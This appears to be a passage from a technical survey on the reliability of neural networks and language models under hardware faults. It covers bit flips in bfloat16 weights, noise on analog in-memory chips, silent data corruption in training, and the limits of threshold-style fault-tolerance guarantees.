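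When neurons fail at random, a wide network's error provably stays close to its average under certain conditions. The failure probability must be no more than about 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³, and each layer needs at least about 100 neurons. As the network gets wider, neighboring neurons must compute similar functions, so that no single neuron remains critical. The activation functions must also be smooth, which excludes ReLU. The variance of the error then falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of neurons per layer, but the mean error does not fall.

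If a network makes a large error with probability below one third, taking the median output of several copies makes such errors exponentially rarer. For a small network that classifies handwritten digits, El-Mhamdi and colleagues needed 20 copies to keep the error within the limit in all but one in 100,000 cases. Their failure model covers the neurons in the copies but not the components that compute the median. The copies also share a mean error, which the median cannot remove.

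These guarantees differ from a threshold because they only limit the loss of accuracy in a network of fixed depth, where no step between layers restores the signals. If a chain of averaging layers loses 0.1% of the remaining signal at each layer, it loses 9.5% of the original signal after 100 layers and 63% after 1,000, however wide the layers are.

### Flipped bits in language models

Computers usually store the weights of a language model as floating-point numbers. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 has one sign bit, eight exponent bits (which set the order of magnitude) and seven fraction bits. Flipping a fraction bit changes a number by at most half its value, but flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into 1.7 × 10³⁸ (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, *RangeGuard*, 2026), which is for practical purposes an unbounded Byzantine fault.

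Ko and colleagues flipped random bits in the weights and intermediate results of two language models and of ResNet-50, an older image classifier. They ran each model 100 times at each error rate. The language models answered four-choice science questions, so random guessing would average 25% accuracy.

Almost all weights are smaller than 2, and the highest exponent bit of such a number is 0, so flipping it multiplies the number by about 3 × 10³⁸. The fourth column of the table gives the probability that random flips hit this bit in at least one weight.

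| Model | Weights | Bit error rate | Chance of such a hit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25 million | 10⁻⁸ | 22% | Some runs collapse |
| ResNet-50 | 25 million | 10⁻⁷ | 92% | Most runs collapse |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.2 billion | 10⁻¹⁰ | 11% | Some runs collapse |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.2 billion | 10⁻⁹ | 70% | Most runs collapse |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 10⁻¹⁰ | 55% | Noticeable loss of accuracy |
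| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 10⁻⁹ | 99.97% | All runs at chance level |

The change is sharp, but it is not a threshold in von Neumann's sense. The models appear to fail at about the error rate that causes one fatal flip on average. This rate falls as models get larger, as it does under Pippenger's crude bound Lε, whereas a threshold does not depend on size. Ko and colleagues suggest that architecture makes language models more fragile than ResNet-50. The difference in size could explain most of the gap, although this estimate leaves out flips in intermediate results.

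Most other bits matter far less. Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory*, tested 16 models by flipping the same bit in every number of selected intermediate results. With bfloat16, flipping any one of the four lowest fraction bits reduced performance by less than 1%. A bit can therefore be wrong all the time without much effect if it changes a number by no more than about 6%.

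Number formats without an exponent also tolerate many more flips. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) tested OPT-125M, a small language model with 8-bit integer weights, at a bit error rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, which flips on the order of 100,000 bits. Most of the 500 runs stayed close to normal, but in 26 the model's ability to predict text collapsed, and flipping a single bit was enough to reproduce some of these failures. Averages can hide such rare failures. In models with one-bit weights, a flip only reverses a weight's sign. *Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories* (2026) found that such a model began to lose accuracy only when 2% to 5% of its weight bits were wrong, depending on the precision of its intermediate results.

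Ko and colleagues limit the size of errors instead of correcting every bit. For each block of 256 bits, the memory stores 16 check bits that encode the approximate range of each number. If a number has jumped to another range, the memory controller replaces it with a typical value from the correct range. This kept Llama-3.2-1B working up to an error rate of 10⁻⁶, about 10,000 times the rate at which the unprotected model began to fail. In El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's terms, the method makes C small. It is still error correction, not fault-tolerant computation, because it relies on a working decoder.

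### Errors within and between words

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped one random bit per run in three language models, Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek-7B and Gemma-7B. They used float16, which has fewer exponent bits than bfloat16. Averaged over the three models, a flip reduced accuracy by at most about 5 percentage points on any of 13 tasks.

Here too, one bit position caused most of the damage. On yes-or-no questions, Phi's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 62.8% when the flip hit the highest exponent bit while the model was processing the prompt. A flip at any other position left accuracy above 80%. A random flip hits this bit one time in 16, so flips there alone would reduce average accuracy by 1.3 points, the whole loss that Huang and colleagues measured for random flips in computed values at that stage.

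A fault's position in the network mattered less. When Phi answered science questions, its accuracy was 81% to 82% with faults in the first 29 blocks of layers and about 80% with faults in the last three. Within the last block, the most sensitive part was the one that compresses a long list of numbers into a shorter one. Huang and colleagues describe the smaller effect of early faults as self-correction by later layers. But the difference is only one or two percentage points, and later layers could dilute an error without restoring the signal to its correct value.

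A language model has something like a restoring step between tokens (words or parts of words), but not between layers. The model computes a score for every possible next token, and in these experiments it always chose the one with the highest score. An error that changes the scores but not which one is highest does not change the chosen token, though some of the error can survive in the stored intermediate results that the model reuses for later tokens. If the error does change the choice, the wrong token looks as valid as a correct one, and the model bases the rest of its answer on it.

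### Language models on analog chips

Analog in-memory chips store each weight as a physical quantity, such as the charge in a memory cell, and multiply and add within the memory. This saves energy but makes the weights inexact. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregression*, ran language models on a cluster of 16 such chips, which did the large matrix multiplications while digital hardware did the rest. They modeled the noise as a random percentage error in each weight, with standard deviation σ.

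More inputs do not necessarily reduce this noise. If the positive and negative terms in a neuron's sum mostly cancel, the sum and its error both grow with the square root of the number of inputs. Weight errors of 15% then produce an error of about 15% in a typical sum, whether the neuron has ten inputs or ten thousand.

Feng and colleagues compared Llama-3-8B, which writes one token after another, with LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model. A diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over many rounds, beginning with the tokens it is most confident about. The table shows the share of school mathematics problems each model solved at σ = 0.15.

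| Model | Rounds | Digital hardware | Analog chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | – | 74.8% | 51.2% |
| LLaDA-8B | 64 | 38.1% | 22.7% |
| LLaDA-8B | 128 | 64.2% | 50.3% |
| LLaDA-8B | 256 | 70.2% | 62.8% |
| LLaDA-8B | 512 | 74.1% | 71.2% |

Llama lost almost a third of its accuracy, while LLaDA with 512 rounds lost 4%, probably because LLaDA can leave an uncertain token blank until it has more context. Feng and colleagues forced a smaller diffusion model to choose a token either at the start or eight rounds later. The delay reduced their measure of subsequent errors from 0.84 to 0.27.

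More rounds reduce the damage, somewhat like additional restoring steps, but the energy per answer grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. The measurements end at 512 rounds, so it is unknown whether more rounds would eliminate the remaining loss. Feng and colleagues give maximum noise levels of 0.03 for Llama and 0.09 for LLaDA, defined as the level at which a model loses 2% of its performance, a cutoff they call provisional. They report no noise level at which accuracy suddenly collapses.

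Other measurements are also consistent with signals passing between layers without being restored. *ABNAT* (2026) tested transformers, the type of network behind most language models, which use attention to determine which parts of the input matter for each token. It reports that noise in analog chips shifts this attention and that the shift accumulates with depth. In *Attention Under Attack*, Rahman and Qian found that the layers that prepare the inputs for attention are the most sensitive to such noise.

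Training can make models more tolerant of noise. *ABNAT* trained models to keep their attention the same with and without noise, which improved accuracy on noisy hardware by up to 11 percentage points. In *Analog Foundation Models*, Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) adapted Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B to analog noise, after which the models performed about as well as digital versions with 4-bit weights. Such training prepares a model of fixed size for a certain amount of noise, but does not provide a way to make errors arbitrarily rare.

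### Training on defective machines

Most of these experiments add artificial faults. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, instead trained models on 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because they sometimes computed wrong results without warning. They compared the outcomes with those of the same training on a healthy machine.

Error rates varied widely between machines. In one part of the model, the worst machine computed 2.9% of the values incorrectly, another computed fewer than one in 10 billion incorrectly, and several made no errors in that test. The errors came in bursts, but they changed the gradient, which determines how training adjusts the weights, by at most 5.1% in any step. When Ma and colleagues trained a model from scratch, its weights gradually drifted away from those on the healthy machine, but its measured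 performance during training stayed nearly identical.

Training can tolerate such drift because many different sets of weights do the task equally well. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B to answer questions, most of the defective machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy one. On one reading comprehension task, the models from the defective and healthy machines usually disagreed on about 5% of the answers. Models trained on healthy hardware with the data in different orders disagreed at least as often. But on one defective machine, accuracy on that task fell from 90.8% to zero because a sudden failure came near the end of training. Two other machines had similar failures earlier, and further training repaired the damage.

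### Faults that repeat

Many of these faults violate the assumption that every component fails independently on each use. A language model uses the same weights for every token, so a damaged weight causes repeated errors. Huang and colleagues compared damaged weights with one-time errors in computed values. On a programming test, one-time errors while the models were reading the prompt reduced average accuracy from 42.4% to 40.2%, and damaged weights reduced it to 38.2%.

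On an analog chip, the errors in the weights can stay the same from one use to the next. Feng and colleagues simulated the diffusion model LLaDA with either one fixed set of errors or new random errors in every round. New errors gave no systematic advantage, so LLaDA's robustness does not come from averaging independent noise. Fixed errors would matter more for a majority vote, because running the same model three times on one chip repeats the same weight errors, whereas three chips would at least have different ones.

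Recomputing a result has the same limitation. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) proposes repeating the latest training step whenever an update looks suspicious, a method that worked for models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. It should work best for temporary faults, since a permanent defect can produce the same error twice. Ma and colleagues suggest comparing gradients with those from another copy of the model.

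Two copies can also fail together because they share data. Huang and colleagues had a model generate the first token of its answer twice and compared the results. This check detected 82% of the harmful faults. Most of the faults it missed had damaged stored intermediate results that both attempts used, so both produced the same wrong token.

Memory faults can also corrupt many neighboring bits, and according to Ko and colleagues, one defective driver circuit in a modern memory chip can corrupt 32, or two bfloat16 weights. They cite Meta's training of a Llama 3 model on 16,384 processors, which uncorrectable memory errors interrupted 72 times in 54 days. Spreading copies across separate chips can keep one such fault from affecting them all. But the threshold theorems assume that failures occur by chance, so they do not cover faults that someone places deliberately.
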